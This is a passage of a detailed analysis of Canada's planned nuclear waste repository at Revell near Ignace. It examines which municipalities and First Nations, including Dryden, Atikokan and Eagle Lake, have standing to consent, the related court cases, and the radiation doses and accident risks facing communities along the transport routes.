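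Dryden has neither consented to the repository nor come out against it. On 14 October 2026 its council announced that it would ask the federal Major Projects Office to refuse the repository "national interest" status, which was an objection to the faster procedure. According to the American Nuclear Society report in nuclear-news, the city did not say that it opposed the repository. Harrison complained that NWMO had not adequately dealt with the effects on Dryden. In February the city had described its council as ready to support the project "with conditions". When it accepted NWMO's money, it had also stated that this did not amount to support for the project or for Ignace as host.

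The timing makes sense because Dryden is still bargaining. The city cannot refuse the repository, so it relies on the federal review to attach conditions that NWMO would have to meet. If ministers list the project, Dryden will lose any influence it has while approval is uncertain. A spokesperson for the Major Projects Office replied that officials would still develop conditions to reduce or offset the project's effects. Those conditions might protect the city well enough, but Dryden would have to trust them before they are written.

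The city has gained some time because the comment period on the listing, which was due to close on 26 October, now runs until 15 January 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026). Harrison won a second term, and the new council took office on 15 November, according to NetNewsLedger's *Mayor Harrison wins second term as Dryden prepares for new council* (2026). The mayor who signed the May submission can therefore continue the talks.

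Some residents want a vote, which the council has not asked for. *Resident*, a registry comment, argues that no deal signed at city hall can replace a ballot, and that Ignace got its say even though a leak would never reach its water. *Opposed to bringing nuclear waste out of Southern Ontario into Northwestern Ontario* also asks why an upstream town could vote when Dryden, Wabigoon and Kenora could not.

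They seem to be right about which way the water flows. NWMO's survey shows that the ground around the site slopes broadly to the north-west, while Ignace lies to the south-east. This does not show that contamination would reach Dryden. NWMO's borehole tests suggest that the rock at repository depth is about a million times less permeable than sand, although water can move faster through fractures. But if NWMO had decided who could vote by how exposed they were to a leak, Ignace would have had one of the weakest claims in the area.

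### Atikokan and the region's councils

Atikokan is a town about 85 kilometres south-east of the site, outside all the circles in the table. On 27 April 2026 its council passed a resolution declaring that the repository could affect the town. The council called on NWMO to include Atikokan in its studies and listed topics for them to cover, including housing, childcare and traffic on Highway 622, a possible route for shipments.

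The resolution worked quickly. The federal agency's final guidelines, which set out what effects NWMO has to study and where, were issued in July and included Atikokan in the local service area, together with Dryden, Ignace, Kenora, Machin and the Melgund board. The town's chief administrator, Jason Young, said that NWMO's tone changed "almost immediately" after the resolution, and the mayor found that the talks had more substance, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Atikokan to be included in Nuclear Waste Management Organization impact studies*.

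The agency might have added Atikokan anyway, and the officials who take credit for the listing had promoted the resolution. Still, the case suggests that a place can enter the assessment by making a formal and specific claim, without having to show that it lies within a certain distance. Getting listed was easy because the listing gives the town so little. NWMO must now study the effects on Atikokan, but the town gets no money and no power to refuse.

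It also puts Melgund and a town more than six times as far away in the same category. That grouping is reasonable for a study of housing or hospital use, where effects spread along the roads, but it would make less sense for noise or the loss of hunting land, which is why the Melgund board asked for its own study.

Other councils in the region see the repository mainly as an opportunity. The Northwestern Ontario Municipal Association, which represents local governments, welcomed the possible national interest listing, according to Davidson's *Two groups have different feelings on DGR designation*. It also called on the federal and provincial governments to identify where they should expand highways, widen them into divided roads or make them safer. The campaign group We the Nuclear Free North called the proposed federal listing a betrayal of public trust.

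The association's support shows that Dryden's objection to the listing does not represent every council in the area. It is weaker evidence of what residents want, because no town outside Ignace put the repository to its voters as a condition of the project. Like Dryden, the association expects the project to put pressure on things that local taxpayers cannot afford to expand, and it wants a senior government or NWMO to pay.

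### NWMO's reasons for drawing the line there

NWMO's *Initial Project Description Plain Language Summary* (2025) gives two reasons for choosing the site: confidence that the rock is safe, and the support of informed and willing hosts. The second reason explains why NWMO needed hosts, but not why it counted only the willingness of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake.

NWMO comes closer to an explanation in the full project description, where it says it obtained the willingness of "the most proximate communities". It also says that the site is in Wabigoon Lake's territory and that the Nation's people will probably feel the effects most. That view is relevant to Eagle Lake First Nation's separate claim.

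NWMO's statement is wrong for Ignace if it is about distance, because the same document places Borups Corners 10 kilometres from the site and Dyment 13. It is true only if "communities" means First Nations and municipalities, which leaves out people who have neither kind of government. Ignace is the nearest municipality, but by NWMO's measurement its boundary is only five kilometres closer than Dryden's. A difference that small could hardly justify giving Ignace, but not Dryden, the power to refuse.

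Of the two towns, only Ignace volunteered. That was a sound reason to work with Ignace, but its willingness could not show that people in Melgund accepted losing hunting land, or that taxpayers in Dryden accepted the cost of a larger hospital.

NWMO could make a better practical argument than the one in its documents. It needs a partner that can sign contracts, plan housing and employ staff for about 160 years, and a township is better suited to this than a volunteer board. Each additional veto would also have let another council stop the project or raise its price. Dryden, with its large infrastructure shortfall, would have had an obvious reason to hold out for more.

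These are good reasons for having few vetoes, but they do not justify leaving the neighbours without an enforceable agreement. NWMO could have promised the neighbours compensation before it chose the site and still let only the two hosts refuse. Neighbours had more influence before November 2024 because NWMO was still comparing two regions and had a reason to keep both content.

NWMO can also defend its approach by pointing to its 2005 study of disposal methods. There it adopted the aim of considering the well-being of every community with a shared interest, including the surrounding region, places along the transport routes and people further away who "feel affected". So it has long considered the interests of more communities than it asks for consent. David Miller's view of the boundary problem would support that arrangement, as long as the neighbours got a proper hearing.

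NWMO's researchers spoke to nearly 500 people and 70 organisations across the area, and Dryden reviewed the resulting report on social and economic conditions. But NWMO's *Ignace-area baseline and community studies* separates that area-wide work from a second set of studies, which examined what Ignace hoped to gain and how the repository might fit the "Ignace community vision". NWMO also sent drafts of the project description to the two hosts for review, and both contributed a chapter. The Melgund board had to respond after publication, in a 30-day comment period that it considered far too short.

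### What Ignace was promised and what its neighbours were offered

Ignace's hosting agreement runs for the life of the project. According to nuclear-news, the township announced in May 2026 that it had received a C$10 million lump sum under the agreement. The planned Centre of Expertise is still to come. The agreement also commits NWMO to helping the township with infrastructure, economic growth and its capacity to govern.

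The hosts also keep some control over the project's size. NWMO says it would need approval from both them and the regulators to bury more than the planned 5.9 million bundles. None of the neighbours has that power, although more fuel would mean more years of traffic and work for them too.

| Place | Power to refuse the site | Money | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignace | Yes, until it accepted in July 2024 | C$10 million lump sum, with a C$50 million centre to come | Reviewed the draft description; must approve any extra fuel |
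| Dryden | No | Up to C$462,208 towards the cost of talks and related work | Negotiating an agreement; named in the guidelines |
| Melgund | No | None under either hosting agreement | Named in the guidelines |
| Atikokan | No | No hosting agreement | In talks with NWMO; named in the guidelines |

Many participants in NWMO's sessions in Ignace wanted to revisit the hosting agreement so that it fits the town's current needs, and some hoped for help with a grocery store and the airport. The township is still in a far stronger position than its neighbours because it can ask for better terms under an existing contract.

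Meeting Dryden's request for equal terms per head would be expensive, but the sum would be small compared with the cost of the repository. Ignace's lump sum comes to about C$8,300 per resident. At the same rate, Dryden would receive about C$61 million, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the project's C$26 billion cost. Fully equal terms would cost more, because the lump sum is only part of what Ignace was promised. NWMO has offered Dryden the equivalent of C$63 per resident towards the talks, which the city is to spend on costs such as lawyers and consultants.

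The same formula would do little for Melgund. Its 49 residents would receive about C$400,000 in total, less than NWMO agreed to pay towards one year of Dryden's costs. Equal payments per person make sense if the repository affects everyone about equally, but a family that loses its hunting land 10 kilometres from the site has more at stake than a family that waits longer for a doctor in Dryden. The Melgund board's request for a protection fund and a property guarantee accounts for that difference better, because the payments would depend on what each household lost.

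## Which First Nations must consent to the Revell site?

Under its own commitment, NWMO needs the consent of one First Nation, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, to use the Revell site. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is on its land too and has asked the Federal Court to give it the same power to refuse. Others would require consent from every Nation in the treaty area, every Nation downstream, or every Nation the project affects. Canadian law requires the federal government to consult Nations whose rights a project might harm, but it rarely lets a Nation stop the project.

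### Wabigoon Lake's decision

Wabigoon Lake's claim is the least disputed. NWMO accepts that the site is in Wabigoon Lake's territory, and the Nation's reserve is 21 kilometres away. Its members voted before the Nation announced in November 2024 that it was willing to continue, whereas Eagle Lake has never held such a vote.

Wabigoon Lake's own review gives the Nation a second chance to refuse, when it will know much more about the design. The review is held under the law of the Anishinaabe, the people to whom both Nations belong, and can also cover questions that a federal panel might not, such as whether the people responsible for the land would be meeting their duties to it.

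For much of Canada's history, governments took land for projects without asking the First Nations who used it. A Nation that has finally been asked has a strong claim to have its answer respected, whether yes or no. That claim is harder to apply when another Nation says it shares the land.

### Eagle Lake's claim to the same land

Eagle Lake First Nation went to court on 20 December 2024, 22 days after NWMO announced the site. Its *Notice of Application* (2024) contains one side's allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

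Eagle Lake First Nation has about 675 registered members, of whom roughly 362 live on its reserve near Dryden. It claims a territory stretching from around Atikokan in the south to beyond Lac Seul in the north, which includes the Revell site. It says its members hunt, fish, trap and gather in and around the site. Section 35 of Canada's Constitution protects Aboriginal and treaty rights to such activities. Eagle Lake argues that its territory overlaps with Wabigoon Lake's, and does not deny that Wabigoon Lake also has rights there.

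Eagle Lake traces the overlap to the time when the two Nations were one. Twenty-four chiefs signed Treaty #3 with the Crown (the Canadian state in its dealings with First Nations) in 1873, on behalf of about 4,000 Anishinaabe. One of them, Chief Kah-kee-y-ash, signed for the ancestors of both Nations and asked for three reserves, two on Wabigoon Lake and one on Eagle Lake. For a time the Crown made yearly treaty payments to both groups from a single list. A list from 1932 was the first to name a separate chief for Eagle Lake, and the Crown has treated the two groups as separate bands since. According to Eagle Lake, nobody ever divided the harvesting grounds cleanly between them, and many families have relatives in both.

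If that is right, Wabigoon Lake is like a co-owner of a field, who can give up her own use of it but normally cannot give up the other owner's. Wabigoon Lake could reply that a veto for Eagle Lake would be just as one-sided, because one Nation could then block what the other wanted for the land they share. But if the project were refused, Wabigoon Lake would lose benefits it does not yet have, whereas if it were accepted, Eagle Lake's members could lose the use of land where they already hunt.

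The shared history could also support a joint decision, in which Eagle Lake would have only part of one vote. Eagle Lake relies on the period before 1932 to show that the land is shared, and on the period since to claim a separate power to refuse. Both claims could be true, but a court might find that communities belonging to one people should decide together.

Eagle Lake's argument from distance is weaker. It puts its reserve about 79 kilometres from the site and calls this "only marginally farther" than Ignace or the Wabigoon Lake reserve. By the federal agency's figures, the Eagle Lake reserve is nearly twice as far from the site as Ignace and almost four times as far as the Wabigoon Lake reserve. The 79 kilometres may be a road distance, since the application also places the reserve about 17 kilometres from Dryden, which is 55 kilometres from the site, a total of only 72.

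The claim to the land does not depend on any of these figures, because people have hunting rights where they hunt, which may be far from where they live. Evidence of how many Eagle Lake members use the land around Revell, and how often, would help the Nation far more than the distance from its reserve. The application gives no such numbers, though Eagle Lake says it offered evidence to NWMO.

Eagle Lake also expects harm even if nothing leaks, because fear of the buried waste could drive people away from the places where they harvest. NWMO accepts that such harm is possible, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it entitles Eagle Lake to refuse.

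### How NWMO treated the two Nations

NWMO knew about the claim for years. Eagle Lake says the two sides met at least ten times between October 2017 and October 2024, and that it repeatedly asked to be recognized as a host. NWMO also paid Eagle Lake to study the project under the same kind of "Learn More" agreement it had signed with other communities. The two sides renewed or extended these agreements several times between December 2017 and February 2022. But NWMO never offered Eagle Lake a hosting agreement, and the Nation alleges that NWMO had been refusing it host status since at least late 2019.

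Eagle Lake alleges that NWMO gave no reasons for its refusals and never told it what criteria a host had to meet or what evidence would help. It did not know, for example, whether to send maps of traplines, treaty records or a list of members who used the site. In the application's words, NWMO "has just said 'no' or said nothing." At a meeting in Thunder Bay in October 2024, NWMO allegedly promised to respond to the latest request, but Eagle Lake says it heard nothing more before NWMO announced the site the following month.

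Eagle Lake contrasts this with the rival site in South Bruce, in southwestern Ontario, where NWMO treated both the Chippewas of Nawash Unceded First Nation and Saugeen First Nation as hosts. Eagle Lake alleges that its reserve is closer to Revell than the Nawash reserve was to the South Bruce site, and only 10 kilometres farther from Revell than Saugeen's reserve was from South Bruce. On those figures, Saugeen's reserve would have been about 69 kilometres from the site. If NWMO accepted two Nations that far away as hosts, it cannot have required a host's reserve to be nearby.

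NWMO could answer that it had a joint body to deal with in the south, where the two Nations act together as the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose members had already voted down a different waste site in 2020. In the north, Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake have had separate chiefs since 1932. That difference would explain why the two southern Nations could make one decision together, but not why a northern Nation with rights in the land should have no part in the decision.

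Eagle Lake says NWMO did not make it a host because NWMO expected it to refuse. Members had raised concerns, and in 2011 elders in the Treaty #3 area had declared their opposition to storing nuclear waste there. Yet Eagle Lake never took a formal position for or against the repository. It says host status would have led to serious talks and then a referendum. If NWMO chose its hosts by guessing who would agree, their consent would mean much less, because NWMO would not have asked any First Nation likely to refuse.

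Eagle Lake infers this motive from what happened and cites no NWMO document stating it. It has asked for NWMO's records on the decision, which might settle the point. Another, more innocent possibility is that NWMO began with the nearest Nation and never properly considered whether another had rights in the same land. But any organisation that needs consent has some reason to leave out likely opponents, so it should publish its criteria for deciding whose consent to seek before it knows who will agree.

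In its 2019 Reconciliation Policy, which Eagle Lake quotes in the application, NWMO commits to seeking the free, prior and informed consent of "impacted Indigenous peoples" before it develops a repository. This helps Eagle Lake's case because the phrase covers more than host communities. NWMO could answer that it promised to seek consent, not to obtain it, and that it still has time because development has not begun. Even on that reading, it would have to ask Eagle Lake for consent if the project would affect the Nation's rights.

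### NWMO's answer and the state of the case

NWMO has publicly avoided the question of criteria. In January 2026, its director of Indigenous and municipal relations, Jessica Perritt, said that the matter was before the courts and that NWMO still wanted to work with Eagle Lake, according to The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet. She called Eagle Lake "an important community in the region". NWMO usually justifies its choice of site by citing its technical studies and willing hosts, but neither reason explains why Eagle Lake was not one of those hosts.

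NWMO thinks Wabigoon Lake's people will probably feel the effects most, which is plausible given where they live. This would justify giving Wabigoon Lake more influence than Eagle Lake. It is also the closest thing to a reason for giving only Wabigoon Lake a veto, but it is a weak one if both Nations have rights at the site.

Eagle Lake wants the court to quash the choice of Revell and the refusal to recognise Eagle Lake as a host. It also wants the court to order NWMO or the government to make it a host, with everything that Wabigoon Lake received in that role. If the court refuses, Eagle Lake asks it to order NWMO to negotiate in good faith to obtain Eagle Lake's consent before taking any decision about the site.

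Eagle Lake may be more likely to win in part than to get the full order. Judges who find that a body acted unfairly usually tell it to decide again and give proper reasons, rather than make the decision themselves. NWMO could then publish its criteria, hear Eagle Lake's evidence and still refuse. But Eagle Lake could go back to court, where NWMO would have to defend its reasons.

The status of the case is unclear. Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al* lists a hearing date of 21 August 2025. But in January 2026 Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, told reporters that the court had not set a date and that the two sides still had to exchange evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The August date may have been for a procedural step. Wabigoon Lake has since joined the case as a respondent, so the two Nations are now formally on opposite sides. No report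 of a ruling had appeared by 5 December 2026.

Meanwhile the federal review has gone ahead. In a letter from Eagle Lake in October 2025, Kempton asked the Impact Assessment Agency, the nuclear regulator and the energy minister, Tim Hodgson, to suspend the review until the court had ruled. Hodgson replied that this was a matter for the agency. The agency opened the planning phase on 5 January 2026, and later that month it told journalists that only the proponent, NWMO, could now suspend the time limit.

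Kempton fears that a judge will find it harder to stop the project once NWMO has spent more money on it. This worry is reasonable, because a court has some choice over what it orders, and the cost of starting again can influence that choice.

Eagle Lake is taking part in the review anyway. In a comment filed on 13 January, *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* (2026), Eagle Lake First Nation told the agency that it was "basically being forced" to take part to protect its rights and lands. It also denied that Canada was meeting its duty to consult. If the Nation had stayed out, the review would have gone ahead without its evidence, but taking part gives the government some support for claiming that it consulted the Nation.

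The rules of the review may change too. The federal government plans to rewrite the Impact Assessment Act after an Alberta court found the revised law unconstitutional, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa skips Supreme Court appeal and plans another Impact Assessment Act rewrite* (2026).

### Wider groups of Nations

Treaty #3 covers much of northwestern Ontario and a small part of eastern Manitoba. Eagle Lake belongs to Grand Council Treaty #3, the common political organisation of the treaty's Nations. According to Eagle Lake, the Grand Council has passed resolutions expressing concern about a repository in the treaty area and still supports the elders' 2011 declaration.

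One could argue that all the treaty's Nations should decide together, because their chiefs made the agreement with the Crown together and a repository would permanently change land that the treaty covers. But a Nation at the far end of the treaty area may have no hunters near Revell, and its vote could cancel the decision of Wabigoon Lake, whose people live beside the site. Eagle Lake asks the court for a veto only for itself, not for every Treaty #3 Nation.

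The Assembly of First Nations, the national organisation of First Nations chiefs, proposed a much larger group. In a report issued days before NWMO chose Revell, it called for NWMO to get consent "from all impacted First Nations" before any critical decision about the site, according to Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine. These would include Nations along the transport routes, Nations in the same watershed and others "whose rights and responsibilities extend beyond geographic proximity". NWMO had not publicly responded when the magazine published its article in March 2025.

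The watershed part of the proposal makes sense because any leak would probably travel by water. The river that passes Dryden drains into Manitoba, so a Nation far downstream could have a better claim on these grounds than Ignace. But a leak would become more dilute as it travelled, and a watershed boundary would give a community hundreds of kilometres downriver the same standing as one beside the first lake.

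The Assembly's last category has no obvious limit, because a Nation might have a responsibility for water, a migrating animal or future generations wherever they live. These may be serious duties under its own law, but they could qualify almost any Nation in the country. Goodin found the same problem with the all-affected principle.

| Basis for consent | Nations whose agreement would count | Main difficulty |
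|---|---|---|
| NWMO's promise to hosts | Wabigoon Lake | Eagle Lake says NWMO gave no criteria for leaving it out |
| Rights in the land at the site | Wabigoon Lake, and Eagle Lake if its claim is sound | Somebody has to judge the evidence |
| The common band before 1932 | Wabigoon Lake and Eagle Lake jointly | They have had separate chiefs since then |
| Treaty #3 | All Nations under the treaty | Distant Nations could outvote the nearest |
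| Watershed | Nations downstream | The risk falls with distance |
| Every affected Nation | All of these, Nations on the transport routes and others | No clear limit |

The voting rule inside a large group matters as much as its membership. Suppose each Nation has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and decides independently. The chance that two Nations both agree is 0.9², or 81 per cent. With 24 Nations, one for each chief who signed Treaty #3, the chance that all agree is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. If a majority were enough, approval would be almost certain. Real Nations talk to one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows why requiring "the consent of all affected Nations" would block most projects, even popular ones.

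A majority rule would avoid the ban, but Nations that want the repository somewhere else could outvote a neighbour that wants it, or distant Nations could accept it on behalf of a neighbour that does not. A fairer rule might give each Nation with rights at the site itself a veto, and give those downstream a guaranteed hearing, monitoring of their water and compensation if it became contaminated. Eagle Lake would then have a veto if it proved its claim, without every Nation in the treaty area having one.

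### Whom the government must consult

The federal government has to make its own list of Nations to consult, and its test is wider than NWMO's. The duty to consult arises when the Crown considers an action that might harm an Aboriginal or treaty right, including one that a Nation has credibly claimed but not yet proved. A Nation does not have to be the nearest to the project or have volunteered. Eagle Lake very probably qualifies, and the agency says it is committed to working with the Nation.

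How much consultation a Nation can expect depends on the strength of its claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak or the harm slight, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the harm serious, the Nation may get a formal part in the process and written reasons that show how its concerns affected the decision. The government generally needs consent only from a Nation that has proved Aboriginal title, a right to control the land itself. Even then, it can override a refusal if it meets a demanding legal test. Eagle Lake is not asking the court to declare that it has title to the Revell site.

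Kebaowek First Nation's case over the Chalk River site tested whether international law had added to these duties. The site would hold up to a million cubic metres of low-level waste in a mound about a kilometre from the Ottawa River. Under Article 29 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous peoples' lands without their free, prior and informed consent. Parliament passed an Act in 2021 to implement the declaration. The nuclear regulator approved the mound in January 2024, after deciding that it had no power to determine how the declaration applied.

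In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), Federal Court Justice Julie Blackhawk ruled that the regulator had made a legal error by not using the declaration to interpret the duty to consult. Doing so would have required a more thorough process, aimed at agreement and adapted to Kebaowek's laws and knowledge. Kebaowek had asked, for example, for hearings in its community and more than ten minutes to speak. Blackhawk ordered the regulator and the site's operator to resume consultation and finish it by 30 September 2026.

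Blackhawk was equally clear that consent under the declaration is a right to a robust process, not a veto. A government can still approve a project if that process fails to produce an agreement. So even the more favourable of the two Kebaowek rulings would not have given Eagle Lake the power that NWMO gave to Wabigoon Lake.

The case still helps decide which Nations count. Kebaowek's reserve is about 150 kilometres from Chalk River, and the disposal site is outside the area where the Nation claims title but inside its wider traditional territory. Blackhawk nevertheless treated Kebaowek's views as essential to the consultation. If the same approach applied at Revell, the 79 kilometres between Eagle Lake's reserve and the site would not be a reason to exclude that Nation.

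But Kebaowek is only one of 11 recognised Algonquin Nations, and two of the others, Kitigan Zibi and the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn, had consented to the project. Blackhawk found that the rights at Chalk River belonged to the Algonquin Nation as a whole, so Kebaowek was "but one voice". The regulator had assumed that a tribal council would coordinate the talks for its members, until the council objected that officials were using it to avoid consulting the members directly. Blackhawk thought it would have helped to agree at the start on who spoke for whom.

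Who holds such rights depends on the history of each people and on who exercises them, and the older rulings that Blackhawk reviewed give no general answer. In 2004 the Supreme Court found that the government owed its duty to the Haida Nation as a whole, which includes two band councils. In another case that year, it found that the government owed the duty to the Taku River Tlingit band and not to all Tlingit.

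At Revell, the rights could belong to each band separately, to the people for whom Kah-kee-y-ash signed, or to a wider group of Treaty #3 Anishinaabe. Eagle Lake would be entitled to consultation in the first two cases and probably in the third. Wabigoon Lake's agreement does not remove that entitlement, just as the consent of two Algonquin Nations did not allow officials to ignore Kebaowek. The government also cannot leave a Nation out because consulting it would take too long. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in a landfill dispute that officials could not compromise the duty to consult for the sake of efficiency.

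Blackhawk noted, however, that the government could not consult all 634 recognised band councils in Canada about one project. At Chalk River, the regulator's staff had looked for Nations near the site and Nations that had expressed an interest, and Blackhawk found this broad approach reasonable. It would also suit a repository, provided that officials checked which Nations had rights in the land before deciding which were near enough.

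### What the 2026 appeal changed

On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Blackhawk's ruling on consultation. The judges held that the 2021 Act provides a framework for implementing the declaration's articles over time and does not put them into immediate effect, as Mach reports in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (2026). Where Canadian law conflicts with the declaration, Parliament must resolve the conflict in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the existing law of consultation applies, and the regulator was right to rely on it.

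The appeal decision hurts Eagle Lake's case, because the Nation argues that the declaration is already part of Canadian law and required NWMO to obtain the Nation's consent. It also makes a similar argument much weaker in *NWMO’s Exclusion of Eagle Lake First Nation in Nuclear Waste Site Selection*, a public comment on the federal registry that relied on the 2025 Kebaowek ruling. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, notes that the regulator may still consider the declaration but no longer has to.

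The government and NWMO decided to address the concerns of communities near the site by letting them refuse it. Eagle Lake's better argument is that this decision obliged them to choose honestly and in good faith which First Nations would have that power. The argument relies on NWMO's promise and the older duty to consult rather than on the declaration, and the appeal does not affect the promise or the duty.

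Eagle Lake's argument has a weak point, because the duty to consult belongs to the Crown, and under the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act NWMO is not the Crown's agent. Eagle Lake relies on a 2016 memorandum in which the government delegated some procedural parts of the duty to NWMO. The court may have to decide whether choosing the hosts was one of those parts. If it was not, NWMO could argue that it made a voluntary promise and was free to choose who benefited from it. That would be awkward for NWMO, which presents the hosts' consent as a main reason for choosing the site.

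The Supreme Court may change the law again. In 2024 it wrote that the 2021 Act had incorporated the declaration into Canada's domestic law, which seems hard to reconcile with the appeal ruling. It has agreed to hear British Columbia's appeal in *Gitxaala*, a case about the province's law on the declaration, and lists Kebaowek among the participants. As of 19 October, Kebaowek had not decided whether to appeal in its own case.

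Kebaowek has had more success with a law that protects species than with arguments about consent. The Chalk River operator needed a permit to damage the habitat of protected species, including Blanding's turtle and two kinds of bat. The Federal Court quashed the permit because the minister had not reasonably determined that the operator had considered all reasonable alternatives for the site and chosen the best one. According to the Canadian Environmental Law Association (CELA), the Federal Court of Appeal reached the same result for different reasons. A Nation without a veto can therefore still delay a waste site by challenging a species permit.

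## How much risk do communities along a transport route carry?

The Assembly of First Nations wanted NWMO to get the consent of Nations along the transport routes, not just those near the site. The strength of that claim depends partly on how the shipments would affect people along the way. A shipment exposes people to a little radiation, and to more if a crash breaks the container open. It also adds a heavy lorry to the road. Fear of the cargo may also lower house prices or disturb people's peace of mind, even if the cargo never harms them.

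### What would travel, and how often

From the 2040s, two or three shipments a day would reach Revell, six days a week and nine months a year, according to NWMO's *Consolidated Information on the Transportation of Used Fuel* (2026). An engineering study for NWMO by Taylor (2021), *Deep Geological Repository Transportation System Conceptual Design Report*, planned an all-road system that would move 5.5 million bundles of used fuel in 30,036 lorry trips over 46 years. NWMO now expects 5.9 million bundles, which at the same rate would take about 32,000 trips over about 49 years.

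About half the trips would start at the Bruce power station on Lake Huron, 1,775 kilometres by road from the Ignace area. Pickering and Darlington, near Toronto, are 1,725 kilometres away, and Point Lepreau in New Brunswick is 2,900. Taylor used a nine-month year to allow for up to three months of delays, which could fall at any time, so the figure does not rule out winter trips.

NWMO is also considering a mix of road and rail. An all-rail approach might need about 60 trains a year instead of up to 620 lorries, according to Link2Build's *NWMO reveals waste-transport options*.

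Most of the fuel would travel in the Used Fuel Transportation Package, a stainless steel box with walls about 27 centimetres thick. It holds 192 fuel bundles and weighs about 35 tonnes when full, so a lorry can carry only one. Thirty-two bolts hold the lid on, and a steel-clad block of redwood protects it in a crash. To be certified, a package of this type must survive a nine-metre drop onto a surface that does not give way, then a one-metre drop onto a steel pin, then 30 minutes in a fire of at least 800°C. It must also withstand immersion in deep water.

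The environmental group Northwatch disputes how much of this has been physically tested. Its *Review of the NWMO's Consolidated Information on the Transportation of Used Fuel* says the physical tests took place in the 1980s on a half-scale model, covered only the drop and the puncture, and were only partly successful. The regulator accepts calculations in place of the fire and immersion tests. Calculation is a normal way to certify a heavy package, and the regulator recertified this one in 2013, but NWMO's summary refers to "drop, puncture, fire and immersion tests" without distinguishing physical tests from calculations. A second package, which would carry fuel from Quebec, New Brunswick and a few older sites on about 12 per cent of the trips, was still a concept in 2021.

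### Radiation from a passing shipment

The steel does not stop all the radiation, so a person beside the road receives a small dose each time a lorry passes. The dose depends on how close the lorry comes and how fast it is moving. If the dose rate falls with the square of the distance, one passage gives

D = π × d × R / v

where d is the distance at the closest point, R is the dose rate there and v is the lorry's speed. For someone 30 metres from the road, d is 0.03 kilometres and R is 0.000013 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) per hour. At 24 kilometres an hour, a slow speed for a built-up area, D comes to 0.000000051 mSv. That is the same as standing 30 metres from a parked lorry for 14 seconds.

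Batters, Tsang and Stahmer (2012), in *Generic Transportation Dose Assessment*, a study for NWMO, reached the same figure and multiplied it by 620 passages:

0.000000051 mSv × 620 = 0.000032 mSv a year

The average Canadian receives about 1.8 mSv a year from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. One passage therefore adds about as much as one second of natural background radiation, and a year of passages adds about nine minutes' worth. A flight from Toronto to Winnipeg gives about 0.01 mSv. This resident would receive the same dose from the lorries in about 300 years.

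That study used generic distances. *Assessing Radiological Dose to Members of the Public and Workers* (Stahmer, 2015) instead used measurements by Carleton University researchers of how close people come to the road between Darlington and Ignace.

| Person | Assumed exposure | Dose per year (mSv) | Same dose from natural background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | 6 shipments at 3 m | 0.0000013 | 23 seconds |
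| Resident beside a highway | 60% of shipments at 20–25 m | 0.0000096 | 3 minutes |
| Resident on a town street | 60% of shipments at 20–25 m, moving slowly | 0.000032 | 9 minutes |
| Shopkeeper near a traffic light | 118 shipments at 5 m, some of them stopped | 0.00011 | 32 minutes |
| Worker directing traffic at roadworks | Shipments passing through the work zone | 0.00054 | 2.6 hours |

Stahmer, who worked for NWMO, calculated this range of doses using distances, times and frequencies that Carleton supplied, but NWMO's 2026 summary credits the range to Carleton. This gives some support to Northwatch's complaint that no independent expert has reviewed the study.

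Some of the assumptions also lower the estimated dose. The fuel is assumed to have cooled for 30 years, although the package may carry fuel that has cooled for only ten. Every lorry is assumed to have a plastic cover that blocks neutrons, although the rules do not require one. Without the cover, the dose rate at 30 metres would roughly double, and the resident in the worked example would receive a yearly dose equal to about 18 minutes of background radiation.

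The estimated dose depends much more on which person is chosen. Batters and colleagues assumed that somebody at a rest stop would spend half an hour near a lorry twice a year, and calculated a dose of 0.00011 mSv. The American government's study for Yucca Mountain assumed that one person would be there for half of all shipments, and calculated 0.67 mSv, two-thirds of the legal limit for the public. The two programmes differ in other ways too, but an attendant who spent half an hour ten metres from each of 310 Canadian lorries a year would receive about 0.017 mSv. That is only 1 per cent of background radiation, but more than 500 times the resident's dose. NWMO could prevent most of it by choosing where the lorries park.

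### If a shipment crashes

Batters and colleagues also estimated the dose from an accident. Someone who stayed 30 metres from a crashed lorry for eight hours would receive about 0.0005 mSv, nearly all of it from radiation passing through the steel. But they assumed the package stayed intact, because it is designed to survive the certification tests, so their estimate does not cover more severe accidents.

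The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked at worse accidents in its *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (2014). It modelled three American containers, two for rail and one for lorries, and calculated what crashes and fires of different severity would do to each. It combined those results with the likelihood of each kind of accident and the population along sample routes. About 99.95 per cent of vehicle accidents were less severe than the one a container must survive to be certified.

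The NRC estimated that an accident would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing radioactive material, so a hundred accidents would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a release. In a release, the most exposed person could receive up to 2,000 mSv. The NRC did not expect that dose to kill anyone quickly, but it is more than a thousand years of natural background radiation and would considerably increase the person's risk of cancer.

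Weiner, Cook and Lopez note in their summary of the study that only rail containers without a welded inner canister released anything. This is reassuring for road transport, but the result does not apply directly to Canada, because the Canadian package also lacks a welded canister and relies on rubber-like seals under a bolted lid. But its shielding is solid steel, so it cannot lose lead shielding in a crash as one of the American containers could.

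The NRC has also lowered its estimate of the risk from accidental releases about 100,000-fold since 1977, using better data and modelling and fewer pessimistic assumptions. The new figure is probably better, but an estimate that can change this much is not precise, and people along a route have some reason to ask which assumptions changed.

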